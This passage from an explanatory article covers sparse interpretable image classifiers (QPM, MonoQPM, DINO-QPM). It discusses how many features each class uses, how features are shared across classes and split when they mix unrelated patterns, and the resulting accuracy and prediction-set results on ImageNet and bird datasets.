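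The second row is the most informative about ordinary networks. It uses the fitting method of Wong and colleagues, who needed about 20 channels per class for good accuracy on ImageNet. With five channels per class and unchanged features, accuracy falls by 18 points. So a ResNet-50 can learn to recognise a class from five features, but an ordinary one does not already contain five channels per class that are enough to do this. Most of QPM's accuracy at this level of sparsity depends on the further training.

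QPM also shows that many classes can share a feature even when each class uses few features. With 50 features for 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average feature serves 100 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured the share of each feature's activation, above its minimum, that comes from its most important class. On the birds, this share averaged 3% for QPM and 2% for the dense network, but 24% for PIP-Net, an earlier interpretable classifier. Some PIP-Net features had 99% of their activation on one class, which makes them close to grandmother cells. PIP-Net was also less accurate than QPM, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute this to class-specificity alone.

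QPM's sets of five features would fail the overlap test for modules set out earlier. Its sets for Rottweilers and Dobermans, for example, share four features and differ only in one for the head. When a photograph didn't show the head, the network classified a Doberman as a Rottweiler. Removing any of the four shared features would affect both breeds and many other classes.

Sharing features among many classes can force unrelated patterns into one feature. If a feature responds to both a kind of wing and a kind of bumper, a picture of the wing also raises the scores of cars. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues found signs of this mixing in every network and dataset they tested. They split each feature by grouping images according to which channels in earlier layers were active, then assigned each class only to the parts it uses. In the network trained on birds and cars, this perfectly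 separated bird classes from car classes wherever they had shared a feature.

Splitting features left the network's top-scoring class for each image unchanged but reduced the support for unlikely classes. The researchers measured this reduction with prediction sets, which are lists of classes long enough to include the right answer at a guaranteed rate. At a guaranteed rate of 88% on ImageNet, the lists shrank to 66% of their original length. Some of the shrinkage may come from the method itself, since it uses the top-scoring class to decide which part of a feature is active.

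The approach also works on vision transformers. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) left DINOv2 unchanged and trained a small network on its outputs to produce 50 features, with five per class. This classifier was more accurate than the usual linear probe on DINOv2. The added network can compute things that a linear probe can't, so the gain isn't evidence that sparsity improves accuracy. The five features per class also describe only the added classifier, and DINOv2's own representation is as distributed as before.
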